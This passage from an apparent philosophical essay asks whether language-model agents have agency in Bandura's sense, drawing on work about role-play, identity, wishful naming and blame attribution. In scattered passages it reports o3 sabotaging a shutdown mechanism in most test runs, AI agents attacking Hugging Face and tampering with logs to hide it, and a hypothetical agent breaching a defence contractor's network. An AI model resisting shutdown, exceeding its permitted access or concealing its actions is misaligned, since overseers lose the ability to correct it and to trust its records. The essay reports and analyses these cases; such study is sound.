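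In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit replies to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that their arguments have worse implications than the view they attack, and that sentience should remain a requirement for welfare. He could be right even if agency doesn't require sentience, since a system might pursue goals and correct itself even though nothing that happened to it was good or bad for it.

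A consciousness requirement would not automatically exclude language agents either. According to global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the memory files of the Smallville agents may already meet this condition. That is a generous reading of a theory about brains, because the files mostly supply text to one language model, which a program calls repeatedly for different jobs.

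## Which thing would be the agent: the model, the program or the character

When a program calls one language model repeatedly for different jobs, it isn't obvious which of them a psychologist should examine for agency. Bandura never had to ask. The smoker who made a plan, broke it on Wednesday and gave away the packet is one man, and the theory assumes that the same person plans, acts and reviews. It even defines several of the functions by this, since self-reactiveness means correcting one's *own* conduct. In a language-model agent, at least four things could be that self:

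- the *trained model*, a set of numbers that may be serving thousands of other customers at the same moment
- *one run* of the model, from the first input to the last output, with its record
- the *whole program*, which includes the model, the scaffold and any stored files
- the *character*, the careful engineer in whose voice the text announces "I'll undo that edit"

Whether "the coding agent" refers to the model, the program or the character matters once there are several runs. It hardly mattered in the invoice repair, which involved one run and one record.

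### Three copies and one file

Suppose the scaffold starts three copies of the coding agent. They use the same model and can all read and add to the same memory file, but each has its own record.

Copy A finds out which tests fail, writes a plan into the file and stops. The plan assigns the rounding edit to copy B and the comparison of orders to copy C. B makes the edit and stops without running the tests. C runs them, finds that a test that used to pass now fails, undoes B's edit and notes in the file that rounding wasn't the cause. Then it finds and fixes the discount fault. A week later a similar fault appears, and the scaffold starts a new copy, D, which reads the file and begins by comparing orders.

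The programmer set the main goal, and A chose the subgoals. For B and C, these subgoals were assigned goals, though no person had assigned them. B, rather than A, carried out the intention that A had formed.

When C checked B's work, this was self-reactiveness if the copies are one agent, because that agent was monitoring its own work. If they are three agents, C was supervising another agent, and B didn't regulate itself. Judgements of ability also depend on which thing is the agent. If only C can open the shop's database, "I can't see the orders" is true of B's run but false of the program.

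Who learned? The model's settings haven't changed, and A, B and C have finished. The file has changed, but a file does nothing by itself. D behaves differently only because the scaffold puts the file into its input, so the thing that learned from experience is the whole program. (A scaffold can also use feedback to train the model, as van Duijn and colleagues point out. The model would then have learned too.)

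The whole program is the only candidate that planned, acted, checked and kept the lesson. But a hospital ward also does these things when the day nurse writes down that a patient reacted badly to penicillin and the night nurse reads the note and gives him something else. A psychologist would look for agency in the nurses first. Bandura's collective agency covers people who pool their efforts, but those people are already agents. Copy B made one edit and stopped, so it is a poor candidate for an agent in its own right.

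A single person with a notebook may be a better comparison. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down every address he needs. They argued that the notebook is part of his memory because he always has it with him and trusts what he has written in it. The shared file meets these conditions fairly well if the scaffold always supplies it. But Otto would still have a past and many habits of his own if he lost the notebook, while the program's model has no information about the shop without the file.

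### Playing an agent

All the copies write "I", and the same helpful engineer seems to be speaking each time. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that this engineer is a part the model plays. Their argument concerns *base models*, which developers train only to predict text. To make a chatbot from one, a developer starts the input with a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue. The most likely continuation is whatever such an assistant would say next. The beliefs and aims in the text therefore belong to the character, as they do in a play, and the model has none. With a different opening, the model would play a rejected lover or a murderous computer just as readily, because its training text contains many examples of both.

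Shanahan and colleagues think an actor with a script is still too definite a comparison. They prefer an improviser, who starts without having decided who the character is and narrows it down along the way. They illustrate this with twenty questions, where a person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. At the end the chatbot gives the object as a teapot. If the person has the program generate that last answer again, the answer may be a saucepan, which fits all the earlier answers equally well. So the chatbot never chose an object or, in Bratman's terms, settled on one.

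This applies less well to the coding agent. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that the chatbot could write its object down in a hidden note, and a plan in a memory file is such a note. The rhyme experiments also suggest that a model sometimes selects a word before writing it.

They concede more about action. Once a chatbot can send emails or use other tools, they write, the distinction between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot". In 1951 Ferdinand Demara, who had no medical degree, served as a surgeon on a Canadian destroyer under another man's name and operated on wounded Koreans. The operations were real even though he was pretending to be a surgeon. Similarly, if a model portrays an engineer repairing the invoices and its edits make the tests pass, the model has repaired the invoices.

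A defender of the role-play argument can reply that Demara was an agent all along, with reasons for his pretence, whereas no agent is playing the engineer. Shanahan and colleagues do say that it is role-play "all the way down". But in that case "role-play" is an odd name, since playing a part is normally something an agent does on purpose.

Simulating an activity sometimes amounts to doing it. A computer that simulates an accountant adding up a column really does add it up, although one that simulates a storm gets nothing wet. Planning and correcting seem more like the addition, because a portrayed plan that reliably steers real edits towards a goal functions as a plan. The steering has to be reliable, since a character that a few strange messages can turn into another character won't pursue any goal for long. A smoker's disgust with himself may be more like the storm. The argument that the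 model is only playing a role is therefore a good reply to someone who takes an agent's apologies for remorse, but a weak one to someone who claims only that it plans.

Shanahan and colleagues set aside reinforcement learning, which changes the case further. Such training favours outputs that lead to working repairs, even if no character in the training text would have written them. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, describe how models trained on problems with checkable answers learn to abandon failing approaches, try alternatives and persist. They argue that such models become *inclined*, as well as able, to pursue goals. That inclination would belong to the trained model and should appear whichever character the model was playing.

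An experimenter could test whether a coding agent's persistence comes from the character it plays by telling it to play a programmer who gives up easily, then giving it a bug that is hard to fix. If it stops after one failed repair, she learns little, since it may just be following her instruction. But if it writes that the job is hopeless and still keeps trying repairs, the persistence can't come from the character.

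### Something to pick out and find again

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language-model agents aren't "normal" agents because it is so hard to say what they are. Before anything can plan or reflect, an observer must be able to tell it from its surroundings, follow it through a single run, recognise it in a later run and describe it without contradiction. Perrier and Bennett think the programs struggle to meet these conditions because of what they inherit from the model:

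- It has no *state* of its own, since it keeps nothing from one call to the next.
- Its output is partly *random*, so the same input can produce different answers.
- It is *sensitive to wording*, and a trivial change to the input can change its behaviour a lot.

They add that the model deals with the world only through text, so it misses whatever the text leaves out.

They don't think memory solves this problem. Stored notes are only more input, and the next output may contradict them. Memory can even make it harder to tell agents apart, because two agents may share a model and use overlapping files, or one may switch files halfway through a job.

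The first reason applies to the model, but the whole program needn't share the limitations of its parts. A computer's adding circuit keeps no data either, but the computer as a whole does. Perrier and Bennett accept that an ordinary program gets a stable identity from its code. A scaffold is ordinary code, and its memory file has a definite location on a disk, so by their standard an observer can at least identify the whole program.

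Randomness counts against agency only if it changes the end being pursued. In 1890 William James contrasted iron filings, which move straight towards a magnet and get stuck if a card is in the way, with Romeo, who will climb a wall to reach Juliet. Romeo's end is fixed, but his path can vary. Similarly, if twenty runs of the invoice job reach the discount fault by twenty routes, that variation doesn't count against calling the program an agent. It would if each run repaired something different.

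The evidence gives more support to their remaining worries, although newer models did keep to an assigned goal under pressure in the simulated investment fund. When Szeider left agents without a task, runs of the same model tended to turn out alike, so an observer could often have guessed the model from its behaviour. That is close to what Perrier and Bennett mean by recognising an agent in a later run, but the observer would be recognising the model, which many agents may share. A particular agent's past is also easy to replace, as GPT-4o mini's borrowed trading record showed, so a memory file does not guarantee that the past it records is the agent's own.

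Perrier and Bennett grant that how much these defects matter is largely an empirical question, and they want developers to measure how stable an agent's identity is before and after release. Such measurements seem more useful than a general verdict, because the answer could differ between a single run with one file and three copies.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, also conclude that the models of the time weren't agents, but they think engineers could supply what was missing. For them an agent is something that things can be *up to*. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair, and it isn't up to a Mars rover whether to explore Mars. What is up to an agent depends on its history, on its repertoire of possible actions and on its surroundings. Its own actions change all of these, and along the way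 it forms new goals. A capuchin monkey that has learned to crack food open with a stone may start trying the stone on everything else.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil argue that a system should count as a potential case of artificial agency if it combined the kind of memory found in one 2023 system, the access to the world found in another, and the ability to make new tools. The first system was the simulated town of Smallville, whose inhabitants remembered past events. When one of them, Sam, ran into Latoya a second time, he remembered their first conversation. But their designers, who compared them to animated Disney characters, confined them to a closed world. The second system, Coscientist, was a program built around GPT-4. It planned and carried out chemical reactions in a real laboratory, but it had a fixed set of four tools, and its memory was reset after every experiment.

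A coding agent that keeps a memory file and writes its own scripts is close to that combination. It is less clear whether it forms new goals or only new subgoals. Their account also supports treating the whole program as the agent, rather than the model, since only the program has a history. But the account assumes that each history belongs to one individual, whereas copies B and C contributed to the same history, and D inherited it without having taken part in it.

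### Counting by goals

Arbel and colleagues face the same difficulty in law. They imagine a man who lets an AI agent improve his internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult systems from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI comes to his door because his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. To hold a person responsible, a court has to trace the act to someone who made or used one of these systems. They call this link *thin* identity. Deterring the systems themselves requires *thick* identity, which means dividing them into units that each have stable and coherent goals.

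They use a story about twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why goals matter. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna won't stop Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each is content as long as *either* of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes, and the law has to treat them as one agent.

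On this view, the three copies would count as one agent if each would let its own run fail so that another could make the tests pass. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face gave up their own runs for the group, while a few others refused to take part. If agents are counted by their goals, the roughly 1,200 on the message board were probably more than one agent but fewer than 1,200.

There is a little evidence on whether models treat their copies this way. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, tested whether models would let themselves be shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. It resisted less when told to allow "the machine" to be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend their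 self-interest to their copies, so they lose less in a shutdown if another copy exists.

A few changes of wording are weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. Perrier and Bennett could cite the first change as an example of the sensitivity they complain about, especially since it affected only o3. The warning about the only copy also resembles a scene from science fiction, and a model playing the computer in that scene would resist too.

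Sharing a goal isn't enough to make one agent, since two plumbers trying to stop the same leak are still two agents. Arbel and colleagues borrow a further condition from a theory that goes back to John Locke, that one agent's beliefs and desires work together to produce its actions. Each plumber's beliefs guide his own actions, whereas copy A's plan guided copy B's edit, which is a reason to count the copies as one agent. But the plumbers may also talk to each other, and it is hard to say how much talk would make them one agent. Parts can also change, as when a developer replaces the model halfway through a project and leaves the notes in place.

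Arbel and colleagues propose creating the units by law, as a practical solution. People would own special companies run by AI systems, and each company would have its own money and computing power to lose. The systems in charge would then have a reason to keep out any others whose goals differed from theirs. Like other companies, these could survive the replacement of every part. This may be sensible for courts, but a psychologist couldn't use it to work out how many agents there were before the companies were created.

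### Agency as something other people grant

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, would say the psychologist is asking the wrong question. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that nothing has agency by itself, and that people attribute it to each other and sometimes to things, and may disagree about what has it. They cite a study in which some people who talked to a chatbot came to regard it as an agent and others didn't.

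They describe agency along two dimensions. *Flexibility* is the ability to control one's behaviour, direct it towards a purpose and foresee how others will react. *Accountability* depends on those others, who may praise or blame the behaviour, grant a right to it or impose it as a duty. Both can be spread over several parties, as when a person sits behind the wheel of a self-driving car that a company designed. Bandura's four functions mostly concern flexibility and don't include accountability to other people.

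Timaite and Castelle suggest finding out whether people hold AI agents accountable by asking users whether they would blame one for a failure, accept its explanation as answering for what it did, or give it a present and expect something in return. They expect at least some of these questions to sound absurd. Blame seems pointless to them because current models don't keep learning after training. The memory file weakens that reason, though giving an agent a present is still absurd. If the programmer writes in the file that B should have run the tests, D may run them next week.

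They also worry, on political grounds, that a company may escape blame for the harm its product does by convincing the public that the product is an agent. This is a good reason to ask who benefits from the word "agent", but it fits awkwardly with their theory. If being an agent only meant being regarded as one, a successful advertising campaign would make the product an agent, and nobody would have been misled. They could answer that the company's wrong is escaping accountability, whether or not the product is an agent. They want regulators to grant and revoke licenses for these systems, as California has done with self-driving cars.

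However, something can be held accountable without being able to act intentionally, and the reverse is also possible. In 1386 a court in the French town of Falaise had a sow hanged for killing a child, but holding the sow accountable didn't give her any new intentions. Alexander Selkirk, a Scottish sailor, spent more than four years alone on a Pacific island from 1704, hunting goats and sewing clothes from their skins. He exercised agency in Bandura's sense every day, although nobody was there to praise or blame him. Timaite and Castelle could fairly point out that he had learned to answer for his conduct among other people. That explains how he became an agent, but he remained one while he was alone.

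Which thing is the agent depends partly on why someone is asking. If the shop keeps overcharging its customers, a court can rule that the programmer is responsible for all three copies, but the ruling can't change whether copy B checked its own edit.

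## Whether psychological terms may be borrowed for machines

Writing that a program "showed self-reactiveness" commits a writer to more than writing that copy C "checked" copy B's edit. A reader who knows Bandura's theory may take self-reactiveness to include self-reproach, whereas "checked" implies very little, since a spelling checker also checks things.

Words often move between fields without harm. People speak of a computer's memory, for example, without thinking that the computer has feelings about its past. The transfer of "agentic" has been less straightforward.

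### How "agentic" reached AI

Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, dates the word "agentic" to the social psychology of the 1970s and credits Bandura with making it popular. In a 1986 book, Bandura used it to describe people who act intentionally and exercise control over their surroundings. Stanley Milgram, whose volunteers gave what they believed were electric shocks because an experimenter told them to, had used it in nearly the opposite sense in 1974. His "agentic state" was the condition of someone who sees himself as carrying out another person's wishes. Milgram's sense is closer than Bandura's to what a coding agent does when a programmer asks it to repair her invoices.

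Meanwhile AI researchers had been using the noun "agent". The earliest indexed use reported in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) is in a 1973 paper on a way of organising programs. By 1995 Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings were distinguishing a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. The weak notion covers programs that run by themselves, respond to their surroundings, take initiative and deal with other programs. The stronger notion adds humanlike properties such as belief and intention. They also warned that "agent" might become a "noise term".

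Bent thinks the word "agent" now means too little to be useful. Two papers at a recent AI conference had "agents" in their titles, but one linked several language models to make medical decisions, and the other used reinforcement learning to train programs to play hide-and-seek. Botti complains that "agentic AI" is a fashionable name for the intelligent agents that researchers have been building for decades, and that people who don't realise this will reinvent existing methods of coordination and negotiation.

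The word "agentic" can also imply too much. Haidemariam (2026), in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, credits Bandura with the word and describes agentic AI as forming, maintaining and revising its own goals. Haidemariam finds intentionality in today's systems in the form of "dynamically updated task trees", among other things. A task tree is a job divided into smaller jobs. The coding agent's plan was a simple task tree, and every step in it served a goal that the programmer had typed. A program that can change the steps can't necessarily revise the goal.

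People who warn against borrowing the word "agency" from psychology don't always agree on what it means there. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) write in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that computer scientists use "agency" more narrowly than psychologists, for whom it involves a subjective awareness of starting and controlling one's actions. But that description is closer to the *sense* of agency than to agency as Bandura defines it. A writer who borrows the term therefore has to specify which psychologist's definition they are using.

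### McDermott's objection

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names like GOAL and UNDERSTAND. He wrote that such a researcher is "merely begging the question" (quoted in the blog post *wishful mnemonics*, 2023), because the name assumes what the program is supposed to show. He advised calling the main loop G0034 instead, then trying to convince somebody that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

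McDermott was an AI researcher himself, and he admitted to the mistakes he was ridiculing, as Ireson-Paine points out in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a short summary of the paper. One of McDermott's examples was the General Problem Solver, a 1950s program that solved puzzles. He thought the name had caused needless excitement and suggested "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

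Suppose the scaffold in the invoice run keeps the model's plan in a field called PLAN and its comments on failed repairs in a field called REFLECTION. His advice would be to rename them G0034 and G0035. A sceptic should still accept experimental findings about their contents, such as that replacing the text in G0034 changes which file the agent opens, or that deleting G0035 makes it repeat a failed repair. Without such findings, the only evidence that the agent plans or reflects is the fields' original names.

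Language models complicate McDermott's objection to wishful names. A program in 1976 ran identically whatever its author called the main loop, but a language model reads the headings in its input. It may treat a list headed PLAN differently from the same list headed G0034, because it has learned from people who usually do what is on their plans. So a wishful name might help produce the behaviour that seems to justify it. Engineers could test this by running the same jobs under both headings. If the agent kept to its list only when the heading was PLAN, the list would really be guiding its work, but the agent's commitment would be much more fragile than a person's.

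The model also produces many of the suspicious words itself, as in "I realise my mistake", and McDermott's advice applies to those too. He put the burden of proof on whoever uses the word, but allowed that the researcher might be "proven innocent".

### Influence over a chair

A writer who defines a psychological term by something she can measure risks equivocation, which means drawing a conclusion from a word that has changed its meaning during the argument. It would be equivocation to conclude that Desmond Tutu could move only diagonally because he was a bishop and bishops in chess move only diagonally. The mistake is harder to spot when the new meaning resembles the old one.

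In *Investigating Agency of LLMs in Human-AI Collaboration Tasks*, Sharma, Rao and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the agency of language models using Bandura's theory. They first studied interior designers, who chatted in pairs about a chair for a given room. The researchers divided the 83 conversations into 454 passages, each about one component of the chair, such as the legs or the colour. A designer had high agency in a passage if she alone had influenced that component, low agency if only her partner had, and medium agency if both had. Annotators then rated how strongly each designer showed four features.

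Sharma and colleagues attribute the four features to Bandura's 2001 article, but only one of them, intentionality, is among the four he lists. Their list matches the subtitle of Jillianne Code's 2020 article on agency in learning, which they also cite.

| Feature in the study | What Bandura describes | What the annotators counted as strong |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | A plan together with a commitment to act | Stating one clear preference, such as a blue chair |
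| Motivation | People motivating themselves through expected results and their reactions to their own conduct | Giving evidence for the preference, such as that blue suits the wall |
| Self-efficacy | A belief about what one is able to do | Keeping to the preference for several turns while the partner argues against it |
| Self-regulation | Comparing one's conduct with a standard and correcting it | Changing to another preference of one's own, or offering a compromise |

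The four features no longer include forethought, so a designer could get top marks on all of them without considering that the client's cat will shred a velvet seat.

The measure of self-efficacy can also score a designer too low or too high. A designer who is sure of her abilities may give up the blue chair at once because she knows she can make a brown one work, while a nervous designer may cling to blue because it is her only idea. A designer who immediately says "OK, let's use the brown" counts as showing no self-efficacy but moderate self-regulation, though Bandura would ask what standard she had compared her work with.

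Sharma and colleagues then had six language models discuss chairs with one another. They gave each model its preferences and instructed it to have "self-belief in its preferences irrespective of what the human prefers". A classifier, a program trained on the annotators' ratings, scored the results. GPT-4 scored highest, and the researchers report that it "demonstrates high Agency", although its score was 1.11 on a scale where 1 is medium and 2 is high. The scores for self-regulation are almost uninformative, because the researchers' best classifier scored only 31.2 out of 100 at recognising self-regulation in the human conversations, and random guessing would have scored 32.6.

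The claim that "GPT-4 demonstrates high agency" is roughly true if it means that GPT-4's side of the conversation resembled that of a designer who gets her way. The study doesn't support the far more interesting claim that GPT-4 has agency in Bandura's sense, because the models were instructed to state preferences and defend them, and they did. These models are long out of date, but repeating the method on a newer one could produce the same kind of claim.

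Sharma and colleagues write mostly about how a model *expresses* agency and how people perceive it, which are reasonable things to study. Designers who were dissatisfied with part of a chair had low agency over it in 43 percent of cases and high agency in 26 percent, so a company that sells a design assistant has good reason to measure influence. Operational definitions are also fine in general. Psychologists have long measured hunger in rats by the hours since their last meal, which isn't misleading as long as they report the results in hours.

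### Tests made for people

Critics can make a related objection to studies that use an established psychological test without redefining anything. A test has *construct validity* to the degree that it measures the concept it is named after. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that psychologists should establish this by checking whether the test's scores relate to other things as the theory predicts. For example, a self-efficacy questionnaire is valid if people with high scores choose harder tasks and persist longer, and if their scores rise after a success. Researchers have checked such relationships in people, but they can't assume that the same ones hold in a language model.

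Psychological questionnaires may not measure language models well, because the models have learned from text that includes many such questionnaires and articles explaining what the answers mean. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this difficulty that Haas and colleagues call the *facsimile problem*. When a model gives a good answer to a moral question, it is hard to tell whether the model has reasoned about the question or reproduced a pattern from its training text.

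Early results gave critics plenty of evidence. In 2023 Tom Sühr and colleagues reported that language models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. The same year, Tomer Ullman altered a test of whether a child understands that other people can be wrong. In the usual version, someone finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that actually contains popcorn, and the child has to say what that person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5 correctly answered "chocolate", but it gave the same answer when Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. A current model probably wouldn't make this mistake, but the mistake shows why passing the standard version was weak evidence of such understanding.

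A low score can also mislead. A model trained to sound modest might rate its abilities poorly on a questionnaire and then accept every programming contract it is offered. A psychological term fits a model only if the relationships between self-ratings and behavior that it implies hold for the model too. For self-efficacy, one such relationship has held so far. The models that Barkan and colleagues tested accepted the contracts they rated themselves likely to complete. Whether confident models also persist longer is unknown, so the measurements do not yet support everything that "self-efficacy" implies.

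### The intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to talk about a machine's goals without first settling what is inside it. He used the example of a chess-playing computer. An opponent could try to predict its next move from its circuits or its program, but would do much better to assume that the computer wants to win and can see when its queen is threatened, and then work out what a sensible player would do. Dennett called this adopting the *intentional stance*.

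Freire and colleagues describe the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the system is really like, but Dennett came to make a stronger claim. He argued that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than behaving in ways this strategy predicts reliably across many situations. Someone who accepts this can boldly answer McDermott that G0034 *is* a goal if treating it as one predicts what the program does. Anyone who rejects it can still find the stance convenient, but shouldn't then cite that convenience as evidence that the program wants anything.

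The fact that people naturally describe a machine in psychological terms isn't enough to justify doing so. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and nearly everyone described it as a story of chasing and fighting.

Describing a machine as having goals also has to predict its behavior better than other descriptions do. "The thermostat wants the room to be warmer" predicts nothing that "the switch closes below 20 degrees" doesn't. Nobody can predict a coding agent's edits from its billions of numerical settings, but a serious rival description is that the model continues whatever pattern it finds in its record. Both descriptions predict that an agent with a long history of buying profitable stocks will buy more of them. Their predictions differ when the agent inherits a bad record from another model while its instructions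 stay the same. In Menon and colleagues' simulated fund, GPT-5.1 went back to its assigned goal and Qwen3-235B continued the pattern. At least in that experiment, "goal" was therefore a better word for what guided GPT-5.1 than for what guided Qwen.

### Horses and chimpanzees

Animal psychologists have argued for over a century about whether to borrow human psychological terms for animals. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. In 1907 Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight. The horse was reacting to tiny movements people made when he reached the right number. Cases like this made psychologists wary of using human terms for animals, and many avoided them entirely for decades.

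Strictly avoiding psychological terms also caused problems. In 1946 Donald Hebb described a two-year attempt at the Yerkes laboratories to record the temperaments of chimpanzees without describing them in human terms. It produced an almost endless list of separate acts in which nobody could find any order. Once the staff used descriptions such as "shy" or "hostile to strangers", they could quickly tell a newcomer how to handle each animal safely. The primatologist Frans de Waal later called the refusal to see humanlike traits in animals that have them *anthropodenial*.

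The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to tamper with the logs. An engineer who refuses to say they were hiding something, and reports only that they "produced log-modifying outputs", may be less likely to wonder what else they might try to conceal.

The case for borrowing psychological terms is stronger for chimpanzees than for language models. A chimpanzee that acts frightened resembles a frightened person because the two species share ancestors and much of their nervous systems. A model's text resembles a frightened person's because the model learned from what frightened people wrote, so the resemblance is weaker evidence of fear. Clever Hans, the horse who seemed to do arithmetic but took his answers from his questioners' cues, may be a closer parallel. Pfungst discovered this through experiments, and a rule about vocabulary would not have revealed it.

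### Restricting only the rich terms

In 2019, the philosopher Henry Shevlin and Marta Halina proposed a compromise in which AI researchers would be especially careful with *rich* psychological terms, which bring a lot of theory with them, and worry less about the others. "Theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think and want, is a rich term. In 2018, researchers at DeepMind had applied it to a neural network that predicted the moves of simple programs on a grid. By contrast, "memory" has had a plain technical meaning in computing for so long that it hardly misleads anyone.

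This is sensible, and it would put all four of Bandura's terms on the restricted list. But a word can take on more meaning over time. "Agent" meant very little in computing when a program was called an agent because it ran by itself, and "agentic" has since made it sound more like psychology. Bent tries to avoid the problem by measuring "agenticness", which comes in degrees, and leaving "agency" to philosophers, but few readers will notice a difference between the two words.

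Freire and colleagues suggest "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some independence while people remain the source of its objectives. The word "tool" cancels some of what "agentic" implies, which is useful if the writer only wants to describe a product. In an argument about whether these systems have agency, though, it makes the mistake McDermott criticized, but in reverse, because calling a program TOOL begs the question as much as calling it AGENT.

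### Who gets the blame

These choices would matter less if they had no effect on how people treat each other. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American volunteers a story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts. The volunteers rated, from 0 to 100, how far the AI and its user had each caused the losses. The story came in three versions:

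| Who decided what | AI as cause | User as cause |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose both to make money and to do it by hacking | 62 | 82 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 80 | 51 |
| The AI chose both | 78 | 48 |

The ratings of blame followed the same pattern. People shifted responsibility to the AI when it chose the means, and it made no significant difference whether it had chosen the goal too. Many philosophers who deny that AI systems are agents put great weight on where the goals come from. These volunteers apparently didn't, at least when they were deciding who had caused the harm. (The group sizes Carro and Lagnado report for this experiment add up to 162, though they say they recruited 159 people, so one of the figures must be wrong.)

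In another version, the AI asked a person to make money and the person chose hacking. Volunteers rated the person over 90 as a cause and the AI under 30, so people judged an AI that had only asked for money more leniently than a human who had done the same. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had neglected to test the system for such dangers, volunteers rated the developer and the AI about equally as causes. This somewhat eases Timaite and Castelle's fear that companies will escape blame by calling their products agents. But the volunteers knew exactly what the developer had failed to do, which the public usually doesn't know.

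Some volunteers heard the system described as two parts, a language model that interpreted the request and a separate "agentic tool" that did the hacking under the model's direction. The user's rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done nothing different. A more exact description of how an agent works might therefore lead people to hold its user less responsible.

All these stories changed the facts as well as the wording, so they show how people judge an AI system's independence but don't isolate the effect of the word "agent". An older experiment, published by Ziv Epstein and colleagues in 2020, tested the wording more directly. Their starting point was Christie's 2018 sale, for $432,500, of a portrait that artists had produced with an AI program. They described an art-making AI program as either a tool or an agent. The wording affected how humanlike people thought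 the program was and how they divided credit and responsibility among those involved.

Banning a few technical terms wouldn't remove such effects. Freire and colleagues point out that even "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" puts a program in the grammatical place of someone who speaks intentionally, though they are cautious about how much difference grammar makes. But some words do carry specific rights and duties. Resnik and colleagues refuse to call AI research programs "scientists", because scientists answer for their work, and also oppose listing the programs as authors. They compare the programs to a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop, causing the damage without being morally responsible for it. This lack of responsibility is a good reason to be careful with "scientist" and "author", but a weaker reason to avoid "agency" in Bandura's sense, since the child may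 well have intended to pick up the plate.

### What each term commits a writer to

Bandura's terms are worth borrowing if the writer says which part of each term's meaning she is borrowing and has evidence for that part. She also has to say whether she is applying the term to the model or to the whole program. The evidence differs from term to term.

A writer may say that a coding agent intends to compare orders if its plan steers its actions and it doesn't abandon the plan for a trivial reason. She needs runs in which replacing the plan changed the agent's actions, and runs in which a vague hint about something else didn't make it abandon the plan. If she has only the first kind of run, she should write "plan" or "subgoal" instead. A sentence beginning "I will" isn't enough to show that the agent intends something, and neither is a preference, such as one for blue chairs.

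Saying that an agent used *forethought* means that it chose an action because of the result it expected. An accurate forecast doesn't support this claim, and the word for it is "prediction". The claim requires evidence that changing the meaning of the forecast changes the choice, while rewording it doesn't. If a separate program supplied the forecast, the forethought belongs at most to the whole system.

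"Self-correction" is usually a better term than "self-reactiveness", because it doesn't imply satisfaction or self-reproach. A writer who uses "self-reactiveness" anyway should say she means only that the agent compares its work with a standard and corrects it. She also has to show that the agent does better after learning how its attempt failed than it would by trying again without that information. She should report who set the standard and whether the agent or the scaffold detected the failure.

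The term "self-reflectiveness" covers so much that a writer should claim only one part of it at a time. A writer may say that an agent judges its own ability if its estimates before starting distinguish the tasks it will complete from those it won't better than the tasks' apparent difficulty does. If raising or lowering the agent's confidence also changes what it attempts, the writer may add that the agent acts on this judgement. The term "self-efficacy" also requires evidence about effort and persistence. None of this would show that the agent examines its aims. To show that, the writer would need evidence that the agent gives up or revises an aim for a good reason but not after an irrelevant message.

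## Agency as a matter of degree

Several philosophers propose giving a system an *agency profile*, which rates it separately on each of several capacities, instead of a yes-or-no verdict on whether it is an agent. A coding agent's profile might include the findings that it plans, corrects some of its mistakes and judges its own abilities a little better than chance, and note that nobody has shown that it examines its aims.

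### Dung's five dimensions

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes agency along five dimensions, most of which have a minimal level and a high one.

- *Goal-directedness*: a system has this minimally if it seeks or maintains some state in many different situations, and if crediting it with that goal helps to predict what it does. Bacteria and chess programs qualify, but a pocket calculator doesn't. At the high level, the system represents how good each outcome would be and which action leads to it, and uses both to choose.
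- *Autonomy*: minimally, the system can start acting without anyone setting it off. At the high level it also relies mainly on what it has learned, and acquires goals its designer never gave it, as a cat acquires new preferences.
- *Efficacy*: the system affects the world without needing someone else to carry out its actions. A language model that only prints advice has none, and a program that acts inside a video game has a little.
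- *Planning*: the system makes decisions that depend on one another, and the further ahead it can do this, the higher it scores. The minimal level is Butlin's sensitivity to instrumental value, as long as the system has learned it.
- *Acting for reasons*: the system has beliefs that cause its behaviour, and it can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. Dung calls this dimension intentionality, but it differs from Bandura's intentionality, which concerns plans and commitments.

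Psychologists test animals for the high level of goal-directedness by making a reward less desirable. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food and then taught them to associate that food with sickness. Afterwards the rats pressed the lever less, although pressing it had never made them ill. A rat acting purely from habit would have kept pressing at the same rate. A note telling the coding agent that the shop has closed and refunded its customers would make the reward less desirable in much the same way.

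Dung treats goal-directedness as the basic dimension. A system without a minimal degree of it scores zero on the other four and isn't an agent. For example, a robot that chose its movements at random might need no help from anyone, but its independence would serve no purpose. The other four dimensions are conceptually independent of one another, so a system could in principle score high on any of them and low on the rest. None of the five requires consciousness by definition, though Dung leaves open whether some forms of agency do in fact require it.

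### The larva and the vacuum cleaner

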